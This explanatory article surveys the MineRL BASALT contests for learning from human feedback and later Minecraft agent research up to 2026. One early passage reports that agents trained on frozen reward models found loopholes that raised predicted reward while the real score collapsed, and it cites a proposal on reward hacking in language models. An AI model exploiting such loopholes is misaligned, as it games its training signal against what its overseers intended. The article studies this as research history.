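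The contest report similarly explains that the good and bad examples may have been distinct enough to tell apart without containing enough information about the task. Shah and colleagues expect that real human feedback would most likely have made the reward model more useful. This is plausible, but nobody tested it in the contest. The labels may also not have been the only problem, since even a good reward model might not have helped an agent with so little practice. Ibarz and colleagues' agents practised for 50 million steps per game. At 300 frames a second, one copy of MineRL would take almost two days just to simulate that many frames, and the contest allowed four days for both simulation and learning across all four tasks.

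Better labels would not remove every risk either. Ibarz and colleagues trained new agents on reward models from successful runs, without updating the models further. In three games, the agents found loopholes that raised the predicted reward while the actual score collapsed. The problem didn't persist when people or the simulated judge kept comparing new clips during training, because each loophole soon appeared in the clips and got a bad label. NotYourRL's rules could not properly replace these comparisons, because they rate all of the agent's play below human play and so mark down real improvements as well as loopholes.

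*RLBFF* (2025), a proposal for training language models, attributes reward hacking (exploiting such loopholes) partly to human judgements that lack explicit criteria. It suggests tying each label to a stated principle, such as whether code is readable. NotYourRL's labels did have explicit criteria, but they were based on who was playing and when, not on whether the agent had done the task.

### Ten hours of feedback that nobody used

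None of the top teams used live human feedback, according to Shah and colleagues, although the contest allowed ten hours of it. Stanford HAI's article suggests instead that many of the teams competing against obsidian improved their agents with human feedback during play. All three winners did learn from human feedback in the organisers' broad sense, because they used demonstrations, and KAIROS also used labels. But the contest did not test what people's comparisons or corrections can add.

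Ten hours might have been enough to find out. Christiano and colleagues report that their contractors took three to five seconds per comparison. At that speed, a team would make between 7,200 and 12,000 comparisons in ten hours, or at least 1,800 for each task, more than Ibarz and colleagues needed in most of their games. But two seconds of video show very little of a house being built. Longer clips would show more but take longer to judge, so a team would make fewer comparisons in the same time.

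Agents made almost no progress on building a house, which the organisers had intended as the hardest task. In KAIROS's own tests, the human players had a rating of 39.05 and the best agent 25.81, which gives a person about a 98% chance of winning a comparison. Even FindCave, intended as the easiest task, was difficult. The best agents clearly beat the baseline but succeeded far less often than people.

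The contest also attracted less work than the organisers had hoped. About 300 people registered, but only ten teams submitted agents for all four tasks, and about five used a method of their own instead of modifying the cloning baseline. There were 271 submissions, compared with 1,190 in that year's Diamond contest. Each submission covered a single task, so these made up at most 67 complete sets of agents. Lack of computing power was probably not the main obstacle, because the organisers gave $500 grants to 26 of the 27 applicants who said they needed one.

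Shah and colleagues suspect several other causes. The submission system was hard to use, particularly with four tasks, and some people found the contest's web page confusing. Entrants could not reliably measure their progress, and newcomers had no quick way to test an idea because even the easiest task was hard. For later contests, the organisers recommended more example agents, simpler installation, better tutorials, and either an accurate public leaderboard or none. They also wanted at least three months for judging, because they had finished it only about a week before the conference workshop.

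## 2022: fine-tuning a pretrained Minecraft model

For the second BASALT contest, the organisers kept the four tasks but gave every entrant a neural network that could already play Minecraft. They wanted teams to fine-tune the network, or train it further for each task, using human feedback. The winning team, GoUp, used the network for walking around and scripted most of the building. Two other teams designed their agents to learn from people's preferences between videos. Both finished slightly behind the organisers' example agent, which learned by behavioural cloning.

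### A network that could already play

The network was OpenAI's VPT (Video PreTraining), which learned from internet videos of people playing Minecraft. Such videos don't show which keys the player pressed, so behavioural cloning can't use them directly. Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022), in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, therefore recorded contractors' key presses and mouse movements and trained a second network on 1,962 hours of this play to work out the actions from the video. This is easier than predicting what a player will do next, because the network is also given the frames that come afterwards. If the scenery slides left, for example, the player must have turned right. This second network got 90.6% of key presses right in a test on other recordings. The researchers used it to label about 70,000 hours of internet video, then trained VPT on the result by behavioural cloning.

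Without fine-tuning, VPT chops trees, swims, hunts and explores villages, but with no particular goal. In an hour of play it makes an average of 0.19 crafting tables, compared with 5.44 for the contractors. Ishida, the main developer of the third-placed entry, points out in the thesis *Spatial Reasoning and Planning for Deep Embodied Agents* (2024) that VPT's memory covers only the last 128 frames, or 6.4 seconds.

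VPT plays with a mouse and keyboard, and the organisers changed the environment to match. An agent now saw only the picture on the screen, with no separate list of its inventory. To craft something, it had to open a menu and move items with the mouse. It ended an episode by pressing Escape instead of throwing a snowball. VPT chooses one of 8,641 key combinations and one of 121 camera movements on every frame, about a million possible actions in all.

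The organisers also supplied new demonstrations of the four tasks, mostly recorded by 20 paid contractors. In their report on the contest, Milani and colleagues say this came to over 600 hours, but *BEDD*, the later dataset paper by Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues (2023), gives 361. The lower figure fits the other numbers better, since the dataset's 26 million frames last 361 hours at 20 frames a second. The $10,000 set aside for contractors would also have paid for only 500 hours at $20 an hour. Either way, entrants had far more to learn from than in 2021, when there were 40 to 80 demonstrations per task. The new dataset has 778 demonstrations of building a house and 5,466 of finding a cave.

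Teams still had at most four days of computing and ten hours of live human feedback to train agents for all four tasks. The organisers retrained the finalists' agents on a single Tesla K80, an old graphics card. OpenAI had trained VPT for about nine days on 720 newer cards, or 6,480 card-days, so a team could add well under a thousandth of that computing. Teams could still write some behaviour by hand, and AIcrowd's *NeurIPS 2022* rules list hard-coded movement and computer vision as examples.

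The contest attracted 63 teams and 504 submissions, up from 37 teams and 271 submissions. But the number of teams that did more than resubmit the organisers' example agent rose only from ten to eleven. Milani and colleagues conclude that most of the newcomers were less experienced.

### Judges who had to give reasons

In 2021 the organisers had relied on volunteers for the provisional leaderboard, and its ranking was useless. In 2022 an organiser watched one recording of each agent and graded it from 1 to 5, where 1 meant random play, 2 the level of the example agent and 5 human level. Entrants could see roughly where they stood from these grades, which did not count towards the final result.

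For the final ranking, the organisers recruited judges on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. Applicants needed at least 10,000 completed jobs, an acceptance rate of 99%, and a score of 65% on a short Minecraft quiz. The evaluation site gave each judge a random task and two videos from the same Minecraft world. It used the current TrueSkill ratings to choose the pair of agents whose comparison would most reduce uncertainty.

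The judge answered several specific questions, such as whether each player had made a waterfall and which had chosen the better place for it, then picked the better player overall or called a draw. The judge had to justify this choice in at least 100 characters, which made careless work easier to spot. The organisers removed 417 answers, about one in eight, for problems such as duplicate or irrelevant text, leaving 3,049 valid answers from 65 people.

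Judges took 5.12 minutes per answer on average, a third of the time the organisers had expected. The organisers paid $3.75 per answer, so judges earned about $44 an hour instead of the intended $15. The evaluation cost $14,849 in total, or $4.87 per valid answer.

The judges called a draw much less often than in 2021, when the rate was 80%:

| Task | Valid answers | Draws |
|---|---|---|
| FindCave | 722 | 28% |
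| MakeWaterfall | 682 | 31% |
| Animal pen | 914 | 44% |
| House | 731 | 44% |

This could mean that the agents had improved and were easier to tell apart. Milani and colleagues report better performance but caution that the change of judges may explain the difference. The 2021 judges were a small group of hired contractors, who may have chosen "draw" whenever both agents failed. The 2022 judges may have noticed smaller differences because they were asked specific questions. Filtering could also have lowered the draw rate, since some of the rejected workers gave the same answer every time. The 2022 videos also included two skilled people and an agent that pressed buttons at random, all fairly easy to distinguish from the other players. Having the new judges watch the old videos would have separated these explanations, but nobody did this.

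### The scores

The people in the table are two of the organisers. The cloning baseline is VPT fine-tuned on the demonstrations for each task.

| Player | FindCave | MakeWaterfall | Animal pen | House | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human 2 | 2.52 | 2.42 | 2.46 | 2.34 | 2.43 |
| Human 1 | 1.94 | 1.94 | 2.52 | 2.28 | 2.17 |
| GoUp (1st) | 0.31 | 1.21 | 0.28 | 1.11 | 0.73 |
| UniTeam (2nd) | 0.56 | −0.10 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
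| voggite (3rd) | 0.21 | 0.43 | −0.20 | −0.18 | 0.06 |
| Cloning baseline | −0.43 | −0.23 | −0.19 | −0.42 | −0.32 |
| KAIROS (9th) | −0.35 | −0.32 | −0.41 | −0.36 | −0.36 |
| KABasalt (11th) | −0.57 | −0.23 | −0.41 | −0.31 | −0.38 |
| Random actions | −1.80 | −1.29 | −1.14 | −1.16 | −1.35 |

The text of the contest report gives GoUp's score as 2.09. This is probably a slip for 2.91, the sum of its four task scores.

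The organisers evidently included the two people and the random agent when they rescaled the ratings, because the eleven listed teams average −0.12 rather than zero. Including these extreme players increases the spread, which the organisers divide by, so the gaps between teams look smaller than they would have on the 2021 scale.

The baseline scored 1.03 higher than random play, and GoUp scored 1.05 higher than the baseline. The weaker of the two people scored 1.44 higher than GoUp. Eight of the eleven teams beat the baseline, one of them by only 0.01.

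GoUp's lead came from the waterfall and house tasks. On the other two tasks, it averaged 0.30 and UniTeam averaged 0.29. GoUp's house score is more surprising than its waterfall score, since no team had made real progress on the house task in 2021.

### GoUp: scripts with better eyesight

GoUp, a team from NetEase's Fuxi AI Lab, noticed that all four tasks follow the same pattern: the agent walks around, finds a target such as a cave or a group of animals, and then does something there. VPT, fine-tuned on the cave recordings, moved the agent around, and image networks were used to detect the targets. A hand-written state machine determined which part of the system controlled the agent.

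The team labelled 25,750 images from the recordings by hand:

| Target | Images |
|---|---|
| Caves and holes | 10,000 |
| Animals, by kind | 4,000 |
| Flat ground | 10,000 |
| Mountain tops | 1,750 |

This is close to the method KAIROS won with in 2021. KAIROS had labelled about three times as many frames, but its classifier could only detect whether an animal was in the picture. GoUp's detectors also gave the position of animals and caves, so the agent could walk towards them.

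GoUp's agent differed most from KAIROS's in how it built the house. KAIROS had replayed the actions of one recorded player without checking the result, so a single uneven block could ruin a wall. GoUp's agent first tested whether the ground was flat by making a few movements and comparing the pictures before and after. If necessary, it dug or placed blocks to level the site, and if that failed, it looked for another. It then built the house from scripted modules for pillars, walls and doors, and used the picture to work out which stage it had reached. To line itself up with the blocks, it used a Hough transform, a standard method for finding straight lines in an image. The edges of Minecraft's cubes are a good guide to which way the agent is facing.

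None of this depends on VPT, so GoUp could have written its building script in 2021. The pretrained model helped by letting the agent walk reliably. Milani and colleagues note that all the 2022 agents could move around the world and differed mainly in how well they placed blocks and how coherently they acted.

### UniTeam: copying the nearest recording

UniTeam, from the University of Eastern Finland, Bielefeld University and an Indian Institute of Technology, did not fine-tune VPT at all. It used the model to look things up. Malato, Leopold and colleagues (2022), in *Behavioral Cloning via Search in Video PreTraining Latent Space*, describe the method:

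1. Before the contest run, VPT processes the recordings. For each frame, the team stores the 1,024 numbers that VPT computes just before it chooses an action. These summarise the current picture and the few seconds leading up to it.
2. During play, VPT computes the same numbers for the agent's own situation.
3. The agent finds the recorded moment with the most similar numbers, measured by the sum of the absolute differences, and copies what the player did next, frame by frame.
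4. It searches again when the two situations have drifted too far apart (a distance above 0.35), or after 128 frames.

If the agent runs into a wall while the recorded player walks on, the two pictures quickly diverge, which triggers a new search. These searches reduced the distance from 0.37 to about 0.17 on average. At the start of an episode, the agent stands still for one second so that VPT has some frames in memory before the first search.

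Copying has an advantage over ordinary cloning when there are several good ways to do something. If half of the recorded players went round a lake to the left and half to the right, a cloned agent that samples a new action on every frame may waver between the two and end up in the water. UniTeam's agent picks one recording and follows it for up to 6.4 seconds.

The method's weakness is that it finds situations that look alike but may be at different stages of the task. A player on a hillside sees almost the same picture whether their bucket is full or empty, but they should climb if it is full and step back to look at the waterfall if it is empty. This may be why UniTeam had the best score of any team on FindCave, which has only one stage, but did much worse on the waterfall task.

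In a follow-up paper, *Behavioral Cloning via Search in Embedded Demonstration Dataset* (2023), Malato, Hautamäki and colleagues tested the method on FindCave with only 100 recordings. The search agent succeeded in 40% of episodes. Three versions of VPT, fine-tuned on the same recordings, succeeded in 15%, 25% and 30%, with the largest version doing best. The test was easier than the contest because an agent only had to spend five seconds in a cave, without having to recognise it and stop, and the researchers chose worlds they knew contained a cave. Another paper on the method, *Zero-shot Imitation Policy via Search in Demonstration Dataset* (2024), reports that search clearly beat agents that learn by imitation, both in accuracy and in the opinion of people who watched the agents.

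### voggite: telling the agent what stage it is at

The voggite team was Shu Ishida, a doctoral student at Oxford, advised by his supervisor João Henriques. Ishida watched the organisers' baseline empty its bucket at random places and go on exploring. In the village tasks, it ran about and occasionally dropped a fence or a building block. He concluded that the main problem was its short memory, which covered only the last 6.4 seconds. It is hard to tell from so short a video whether a player is still looking for a site or has already started to build, so the recordings seem to show players doing different things in the same situation.

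Ishida first tried to discover the stages automatically, by training a network to group frames that occur close together in a recording. He gave this up, partly because the grouping also depended on the current frame or a few seconds at most, so it had the same weakness as the agent. Instead he looked for an action that marks a change of stage. In three of the four tasks this is the first "use" command, which empties a bucket or places a block:

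- **Waterfall.** The agent turns around, walks backwards for five seconds and ends the episode. Since it was facing the drop when it poured the water, this should take it down the slope with the waterfall in view.
- **Pen and house.** The agent becomes less likely to move and more likely to place blocks, so it keeps building where it started.
- **Cave.** There is no trigger.

He also changed the training. VPT processed each recording once, and the team stored the results, so that only a small network on top had to learn. This made training much faster and let the team shuffle the frames, which is normally impossible with VPT because it must process them in order. The network's loss gave more weight to rare actions:

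$$L = -\sum_t w(a_t)\,\log \pi(a_t \mid s_t), \qquad w(a) \propto \frac{1}{\text{frequency of } a}$$

Here π is the probability that the network assigns to the recorded player's action. If the recordings contain 1,000 frames of walking and ten of placing a block, each block-placing frame counts 100 times as much as a walking frame. WinOrGoHome had also weighted frames in the 2021 Diamond contest, but by how much the inventory changed.

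The scores show roughly which changes helped. On FindCave, where voggite used no trigger, it scored 0.64 more than the baseline, so the new training method must have helped. The gain on the waterfall task was about the same. On the animal pen task, voggite did no better than the baseline, possibly because its trigger keeps the agent in one place, while the task also requires it to fetch two animals.

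Ishida writes that he hard-coded the triggers because he ran short of time, and that he would prefer an agent that learns its own stages. But GoUp also separated the stages by hand, with its state machine, and won the contest. The organisers later modelled the example code in *BEDD* on the other half of voggite's design, a small cloned network on top of a frozen VPT.

### Two entries that learned from preferences

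KAIROS replaced the script and image classifier it had used in 2021 with a method that fine-tunes VPT on people's preferences, as the organisers had asked. It called the method Preference-Based IQ-Learning (PIQL).

PIQL starts from IQ-Learn, the imitation algorithm that obsidian used in 2021. While the agent practises, people watch pairs of videos of its attempts and choose the better one, and a reward model on top of VPT learns to predict their choices. The critic then learns from both sources. In outline, its loss is

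$$L_Q = L_{\text{IQ}} + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\big(Q(s,a) - \gamma V(s') - \hat{r}(s,a)\big)^2\big]$$

The first term is IQ-Learn's loss, which favours the actions people took in the recordings. In the second term, Q(s, a) − γV(s′) is the reward that the Q-network implies, and r̂ is the reward from the model of people's preferences. This second term is smallest when the two rewards agree, and λ sets its weight.

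Suppose the agent empties its bucket into a ditch. This resembles the pouring in the recordings, so the Q-network might imply a reward of 0.4. If people preferred videos of high waterfalls, the reward model might give the same action −0.6. The squared difference is then 1, and training makes the agent less likely to pour water into ditches. An agent can't learn this by cloning good demonstrations, because they contain no examples of pouring water into a ditch that are labelled as bad.

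Two further terms keep the agent from changing too quickly. One penalises it for departing from the recorded players' actions and the other for departing from its own previous version. PIQL also avoids the main fault of NotYourRL's 2021 reward model. That model learned from automatic labels, whereas PIQL uses people's comparisons of the agent's own attempts.

KABasalt, a team based mainly in Karlsruhe, planned to train its agent first by imitation and then with a reward model. Much of its work went into connecting VPT to two existing libraries, one for imitation learning and one for RL, which were designed for a different kind of network. Milani and colleagues describe this connection as the team's main contribution and report that the team was still developing its method after the contest.

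### Why the low scores prove little

KAIROS finished 0.04 below the cloning baseline and KABasalt 0.06 below it. Both gaps come mainly from the animal pen, where 44% of all comparisons were draws. On the other three tasks together, KAIROS averaged −0.34, the baseline −0.36 and KABasalt −0.37. These differences are too small to show that learning from preferences made the agents worse, but neither team came close to the improvement that voggite got from better cloning.

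The contest also did not include a version of either agent without the preferences. Both teams changed several things at once, so some other problem, such as unstable RL, could have cancelled out a benefit from the preferences.

Teams also had little time. A team that divided its budget equally had one day on an old graphics card and two and a half hours of feedback for each task. That is enough feedback for about 29 comparisons at the speed of the contest's judges. Judging short clips without writing explanations would be much faster, but short clips show less of a task that takes several minutes.

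The contest's advisers judged the two entries more favourably. Each of the five gave a $1,000 research prize to a team of their choice after reading its description and watching its agent. UniTeam and KABasalt got two votes each and KAIROS got one. According to Milani and colleagues, the advisers preferred elegant and ambitious ideas even if the scores were fairly low. The organisers had hoped such prizes would offset the advantage of scripts on the leaderboard. For later contests, they recommended giving entrants a wider range of example agents, so that a team interested in human feedback could start from working code.

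Members of KAIROS later tried a simpler version, described in *DIP-RL* (Novoseller, Goecks and colleagues, 2023). They cut VPT's roughly one million actions to 216 because, they explain, the full set had been too large to learn with their data. They also replaced people's comparisons with an automatic rule that always ranked human play above the agent's. They tested the method on chopping trees in a single fixed world, where the agent trained for 800,000 steps and could collect at most four logs.

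The agent with the learned reward collected about two and a half times as many logs per episode as one trained by RL on the true reward. But the second agent had no demonstrations, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward model. SQIL, which also learns from demonstrations, collected 13.8% more logs on average than the agent with the learned reward. However, the agent with the learned reward had the best single episode, collecting all four logs.

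## The diamond task after the competitions, 2022 to 2026

Once researchers dropped the limit of eight million frames, an agent found diamonds about as often as people do. In 2022 OpenAI trained a version of VPT, the model it also supplied for that year's BASALT contest, to make a diamond pickaxe within ten minutes. The pickaxe requires three diamonds, and the agent had to craft by moving items around menus with the mouse. It obtained a diamond in almost 20% of episodes and the pickaxe in 2.5%. Human players with the same goal and twice as much time found diamonds in 15% of episodes.

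After learning from internet videos by behavioural cloning, the agent trained with reinforcement learning (RL) for about 14 billion frames, 1,750 times the old limit. That is about 194,000 hours of play, so the 230,000 hours that Ryu and colleagues give seems too high. An agent that skipped the videos and started the same RL from random weights never even learned to collect logs reliably. OpenAI also penalised the agent for drifting away from the cloned network, much as the i4DS team had done in 2019 to prevent forgetting. Without this penalty, the agent never got beyond a crafting table.

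OpenAI put the best earlier diamond rate at about 0.1%, overlooking WinOrGoHome's agent, which found 21 diamonds in 100 episodes in 2021. That agent needed less than a fifth as much practice as VPT's agent, but it chose from a short hand-made list of actions, whereas VPT's agent used ordinary keyboard and mouse controls.

### Dreamer 4: practice inside a learned copy of the game

Google DeepMind's Dreamer 4, from September 2025, learned Minecraft without playing it. According to *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, it learned from 2,541 hours of play that OpenAI's contractors had recorded, with a keyboard and mouse action for every frame. This is about 183 million frames, three times as many as in the competition's dataset. The paper gives this as a hundredth of VPT's data, counting 270,000 hours of internet video. But OpenAI kept only about 70,000 of those hours after filtering,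 so VPT's data was closer to 28 times as large.

Training has three phases:

1. A world model learns to predict the next frame from the previous frames and the player's actions.
2. The same network learns to imitate the players on 20 small tasks, such as mining a log, and to predict when a task earns a reward.
3. The agent practises these tasks inside the world model by RL.

The world model generates each frame by removing noise. During training, it receives a mixture of random noise x₀ and a compressed real frame x₁,

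$$x_\tau = (1-\tau)\,x_0 + \tau\,x_1$$

and learns to recover x₁. To generate a new frame, it starts from pure noise (τ = 0) and works towards τ = 1 in steps. The first version needed 64 steps and produced 0.8 frames a second on one graphics card. The final model also receives the size of the step as an input, and it learns to make one large step end up where two half-sized steps would. It needs only four steps and, with a more efficient network, reaches 21 frames a second, slightly faster than the game itself.

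In the third phase, the agent compares the reward from its imagined play with what it expected. A is the difference. Training minimises

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{A<0}[\ln \pi(a \mid s)] - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{A\ge 0}[\ln \pi(a \mid s)] + 0.3\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{clone}})\big]$$

The first two terms make an action less likely if it turned out worse than expected and more likely otherwise. Only the sign of A matters, so a result slightly better than expected counts as much as one far better, and Dreamer 4 doesn't need DreamerV3's rescaling of rewards. The last term measures how far the policy π has moved from the cloned policy and keeps π close to what people do.

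The imagined game is not fully accurate. Its memory covers only the last 9.6 seconds, and items in the inventory sometimes change for no reason. Still, a person playing inside it completed 14 of 16 tasks, such as building a wall, compared with five in the best earlier Minecraft model.

### What helped Dreamer 4 most

The researchers tested each agent in 1,000 one-hour episodes. "VPT" here is the version without RL. The Gemma agent is a general vision-language model that the researchers trained to play by cloning. The last row is calculated by multiplying each published rate by the competition's points for that item.

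| Item (% of episodes) | Dreamer 4 | World model, cloning | Gemma 3, cloning | Cloning from scratch | VPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 99.1 | 99.6 | 98.5 | 97.3 | 84.3 |
| Planks | 98.9 | 99.6 | 98.3 | 95.7 | 65.3 |
| Stick | 98.7 | 98.9 | 97.7 | 95.0 | 52.6 |
| Crafting table | 98.5 | 99.1 | 97.2 | 93.5 | 4.7 |
| Wooden pickaxe | 96.6 | 97.3 | 94.1 | 86.5 | 0.0 |
| Stone | 95.9 | 97.2 | 91.6 | 83.9 | 6.9 |
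| Stone pickaxe | 90.1 | 89.4 | 76.7 | 53.8 | 0.0 |
| Furnace | 58.1 | 51.1 | 42.4 | 16.2 | 0.0 |
| Iron ore | 66.7 | 62.9 | 46.3 | 26.5 | 0.1 |
| Iron ingot | 39.5 | 27.8 | 22.5 | 4.3 | 0.1 |
| Iron pickaxe | 29.0 | 16.9 | 11.2 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| Diamond | 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Competition points | 256.0 | 198.3 | 158.1 | 77.2 | 5.7 |

An agent trained by cloning alone scored 77 points when it started from scratch and 198 when it started from the world model, which had already learned to predict video. Practice inside the world model then raised the score to 256, a smaller gain.

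Another large part of the result came from a fixed list of 25 steps that set the agent's next task during the test, starting with 10 logs and 20 planks. When the researchers left out the task labels, the cloned agent with the world model made an iron pickaxe in 0.1% of episodes instead of 16.9%, and its score dropped from 198 to 66. The competition's research track would not have allowed such a list, because it banned hand-written rules for switching between subtasks.

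The plain cloning agent scored 77.2 points, almost exactly what X3 scored when it won the research track in 2021. Compared with X3, the cloning agent had more recordings, the list of steps and four times as long per episode, but also harder controls.

Dreamer 4 found only seven diamonds in 1,000 episodes, so its true rate could easily be half or twice as high. The successful episodes took 20.7 minutes on average, so the competition's 15-minute limit would probably have cut off most of them. Ryu and colleagues' system, Mirror, later reached 5.5% without practice in the game, nearly eight times Dreamer 4's rate. That result also came from just seven diamonds, in 128 episodes.

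### How many recorded actions a world model needs

Internet videos come without recorded actions, so the Dreamer 4 researchers tested how many recorded actions a world model needs. They trained versions of the model on all 2,541 hours of video with most of the actions hidden, then measured how closely each version's predictions matched the real video over the next 16 frames. On the scale below, 0% is a model trained with no actions and 100% is one trained with all of them.

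| Hours with actions | Pixel accuracy (PSNR) | Structural similarity (SSIM) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 53% | 75% |
| 100 | 85% | 100% |

In another test, the model received video from the game's normal world and two other dimensions, which have different landscapes and blocks, but actions only from the normal world. It still reached 76% and 80% on the same two measures when it predicted the effects of actions in the other dimensions.

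This result suggests that a world model can learn most of what it needs from video alone. The result doesn't show that an agent could find diamonds with 100 hours of recorded actions, because 16 frames are less than a second of play and the diamond agent learned to imitate players from the full set of actions.

### Instruct-to-Act: a language model gives the instructions

*Decoupling Planning and Control for Instructable Agents* (Tang, Allen and colleagues, 2026) combines a DreamerV3-style controller with a language model that can process images. The language model takes in images of the game and writes a short instruction, such as "Mine stone blocks with a wooden pickaxe". The controller turns the instruction into actions and signals when it has finished. It keeps acting while the language model plans, which makes the system almost three times as fast as one whose controller waits.

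No person recorded any play for it. The controller practised without instructions, and GPT-4o then wrote instructions that would have led to short stretches of this practice. If the controller had walked to a tree and chopped it, for example, the instruction might be "chop the tree". The controller learned to repeat its own actions when it received the matching instruction, while RL continued to improve its play.

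They tested it on ObtainDiamond and kept more of the competition's rules than most later work:

| | Research track, 2021 | Instruct-to-Act |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | 64 × 64 picture, encoded inventory | 64 × 64 picture, readable inventory |
| Actions | encoded | readable, with crafting commands |
| Episode | up to 18,000 frames | up to 18,000 frames |
| Practice | up to eight million frames | about 5.5 million steps |
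| Human recordings | 60 million frames | none |
| Pretrained networks | public ones with no Minecraft training | public image and text networks, plus GPT-4o |
| Training | by the organisers, four days on one graphics card | by the researchers, about a day on four cards |

GPT-4o is the most important difference, because its training text almost certainly covers Minecraft. The system scored 11.7 with GPT-4o as the planner, compared with 8.2 for the controller alone, 8.6 for DreamerV3, and 10.4 for GPT-4o when it chose the low-level actions itself. The meaning of the instructions also mattered. With a different planner, a controller trained on GPT-4o's descriptions scored 11.1, while one trained on random strings scored 8.3.

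None of these scores shows how often an agent found a diamond. Tang and colleagues say that each score is a sum of rewards for milestones, but they don't say how many points each milestone is worth. The twelve items can't be worth one point each, because another agent in their comparison scored 12.3. If they used the competition's points, a score of 11.7 is barely more than an agent would earn by getting as far as a crafting table. The scores therefore show that instructions helped, but they can't be compared with the scores of the competition entries.

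### Beating the whole game with programs

In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported that a team of AI agents had completed Minecraft by defeating the Ender Dragon, its final boss. Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026), in *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, describe four copies of a general coding agent that started with nothing in a random world. They had diamonds within two hours. They won after 27 hours and 14 minutes, during which they died 605 times.

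The agents wrote short JavaScript programs for Mineflayer, an open-source library for controlling Minecraft characters, and read the text that came back. They didn't look at a screen or press keys. One program could walk to a place and mine all the iron ore within 16 blocks, while a route-finding plugin handled obstacles. The agents wrote 2,783 programs and shared advice through the game's chat and a common set of notes.

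The run cost about $520 up to the win at Google's introductory prices, or $1,040 at standard prices. Faldor and colleagues describe only this run, on Easy difficulty, so it's unknown how reliably the agents can repeat it. They also mention two earlier dragon kills by hobby projects. One gave a single Claude Opus 5 agent 37 ready-made tools, and the other played a fixed world on Peaceful difficulty.

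The four players used about 7.7 million frames in total, just under the old practice limit. But the competitions tested how much an agent could learn from that much practice, and these agents had already learned from their training data how to play Minecraft and use Mineflayer. They also avoided two problems that had held back the competitions' agents. They could break a block with a single command instead of a long sequence of frames, and Mineflayer gave them an exact list of nearby blocks, including ones hidden behind solid rock. Faldor and colleagues say that playing from pixels remains much harder.

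In *EviCraft*, Yi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much the hidden information helps. They let six language models play using similar tools, with access either to every block in the surrounding area or only to blocks the character had touched or had a clear line of sight to. Within an hour of game time, three mid-sized models reached a diamond in 76–94% of runs with full access, but in 32–40% without it. The strongest model reached one in 72% of runs without full access.

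Much of such agents' apparent skill at finding diamonds therefore comes from tools that have access to the ore's location. The competition's agents had to search for the ore, and most of the better ones failed at that stage. Even the stricter version of this test is much easier than playing from pixels, because the character sees in every direction, even in the dark, and the software identifies each block correctly.

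### Has anyone solved the original task?

No result has turned up, as of early December 2026, in which an agent obtained a diamond under the original limits. The later systems all relaxed some of them:

| System | Human play | Practice in the game | Controls | Diamonds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VPT with RL, 2022 | about 2,000 hours with actions, 70,000 hours of video | 14 billion frames | keyboard and mouse | almost 20% of 10-minute episodes |
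| Dreamer 4, 2025 | 2,541 hours with actions | none | keyboard and mouse | 0.7% of 60-minute episodes |
| Instruct-to-Act, 2026 | none recorded | about 5.5 million steps | game actions and crafting commands | rate not given |
| Gemini 4 Argon team, 2026 | none recorded for the run | no training in the game | JavaScript programs | yes, in its only run |

Dreamer 4 meets the limit on practice because it used no frames. But it learned from recordings outside the competition's dataset, trained on at least 256 specialised processors, and relied on the list of steps. Mao and colleagues note that only 211 of the competition's recordings came from the diamond task, so an entrant had far fewer examples of the later steps.

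Agents that learn by playing still seem to need more than eight million frames to find a diamond. In Ryu and colleagues' comparison, neither Mirror nor DreamerV3 had found one after about ten million frames. One version of Mirror found its first after about 80 hours of play, or 5.8 million frames, but it was following pictures of what VPT's RL agent would do next, and that agent had already practised for 14 billion frames.

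## BASALT as a test of learning from human feedback, 2023 to 2026

In 2023, after the second BASALT contest, the organisers released the BASALT Evaluation and Demonstrations Dataset (BEDD), which gave other research groups what they needed to test new agents without waiting for a third contest. It contains recordings of people doing the four tasks, the videos the judges watched in 2022 and the judges' answers. Few groups seem to have used it. MIT's Mirror, from October 2026, was the best learning agent in the latest comparison. It found caves in most worlds and sometimes made a waterfall, but it never completed an animal pen or a house.

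### A leaderboard for later agents

Milani and colleagues collected 13,928 videos of human play. Some long episodes take up two or three files, so these make 13,128 complete attempts.

| Task | Demonstrations | Average length | Time to judge one pair of videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| FindCave | 5,466 | 1.0 minute | 5.0 minutes |
| MakeWaterfall | 4,176 | 1.4 minutes | 4.9 minutes |
| Animal pen | 2,708 | 2.0 minutes | 5.3 minutes |
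| House | 778 | 6.5 minutes | 6.3 minutes |

The dataset counts a demonstration as a success if the player ended it with the Escape key, which happened in 95% of demonstrations. This is only a rough guide to quality. In one cave recording, the player pressed Escape in under two seconds, probably by accident, and this counts as a success. In 67 others, the player found a cave but kept exploring, and these count as failures. Milani and colleagues think such cases make up less than 1% of the data.

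The other half of BEDD holds 3,049 comparisons among 17 players: agents from 13 of the 2022 teams, the cloning baseline, an agent that acts at random, and two of the organisers. The judges also answered specific questions about each pair of videos, bringing the total to 27,905 answers, about nine per pair.

To add a new agent, researchers run it in 11 fixed worlds per task and have people compare videos of its play with the stored ones. The agent may see only the screen image, and researchers may not modify the game. They may simplify the actions if they do so for every method they compare. Milani and colleagues wanted to avoid what had happened with the diamond task, which many researchers claimed to have solved, often after giving their agents hidden game data, hand-picked actions or easier game mechanics.

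The rules omit the contests' limits on computing and human feedback. A reader had asked in an online discussion, *BASALT: A Benchmark for Learning from Human Feedback*, whether later users would have to state how much task-specific feedback they used. The answer was "probably not", since readers should be able to work it out from each paper. Two agents can therefore appear together on the leaderboard even if one needed far more human help.

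### What it costs to judge one more agent

The judges spent 273 hours on the 3,049 comparisons, or about 5.4 minutes on each, and each comparison cost $4.87. Every comparison involves two players, so the average player appeared in 359 of them. Judging a new agent in the same number of comparisons would take about 32 hours and cost about $1,750 at 2022 prices. Without the stored results, judging all 18 players from scratch would cost nine times as much.

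A research group can probably afford to spend $1,750 on judging the final result in a paper, but not on judging every change it makes along the way. Judging 20 versions of an agent would cost $35,000. Paying judges the lower wage the organisers had intended would reduce the cost, but not enough for daily use.

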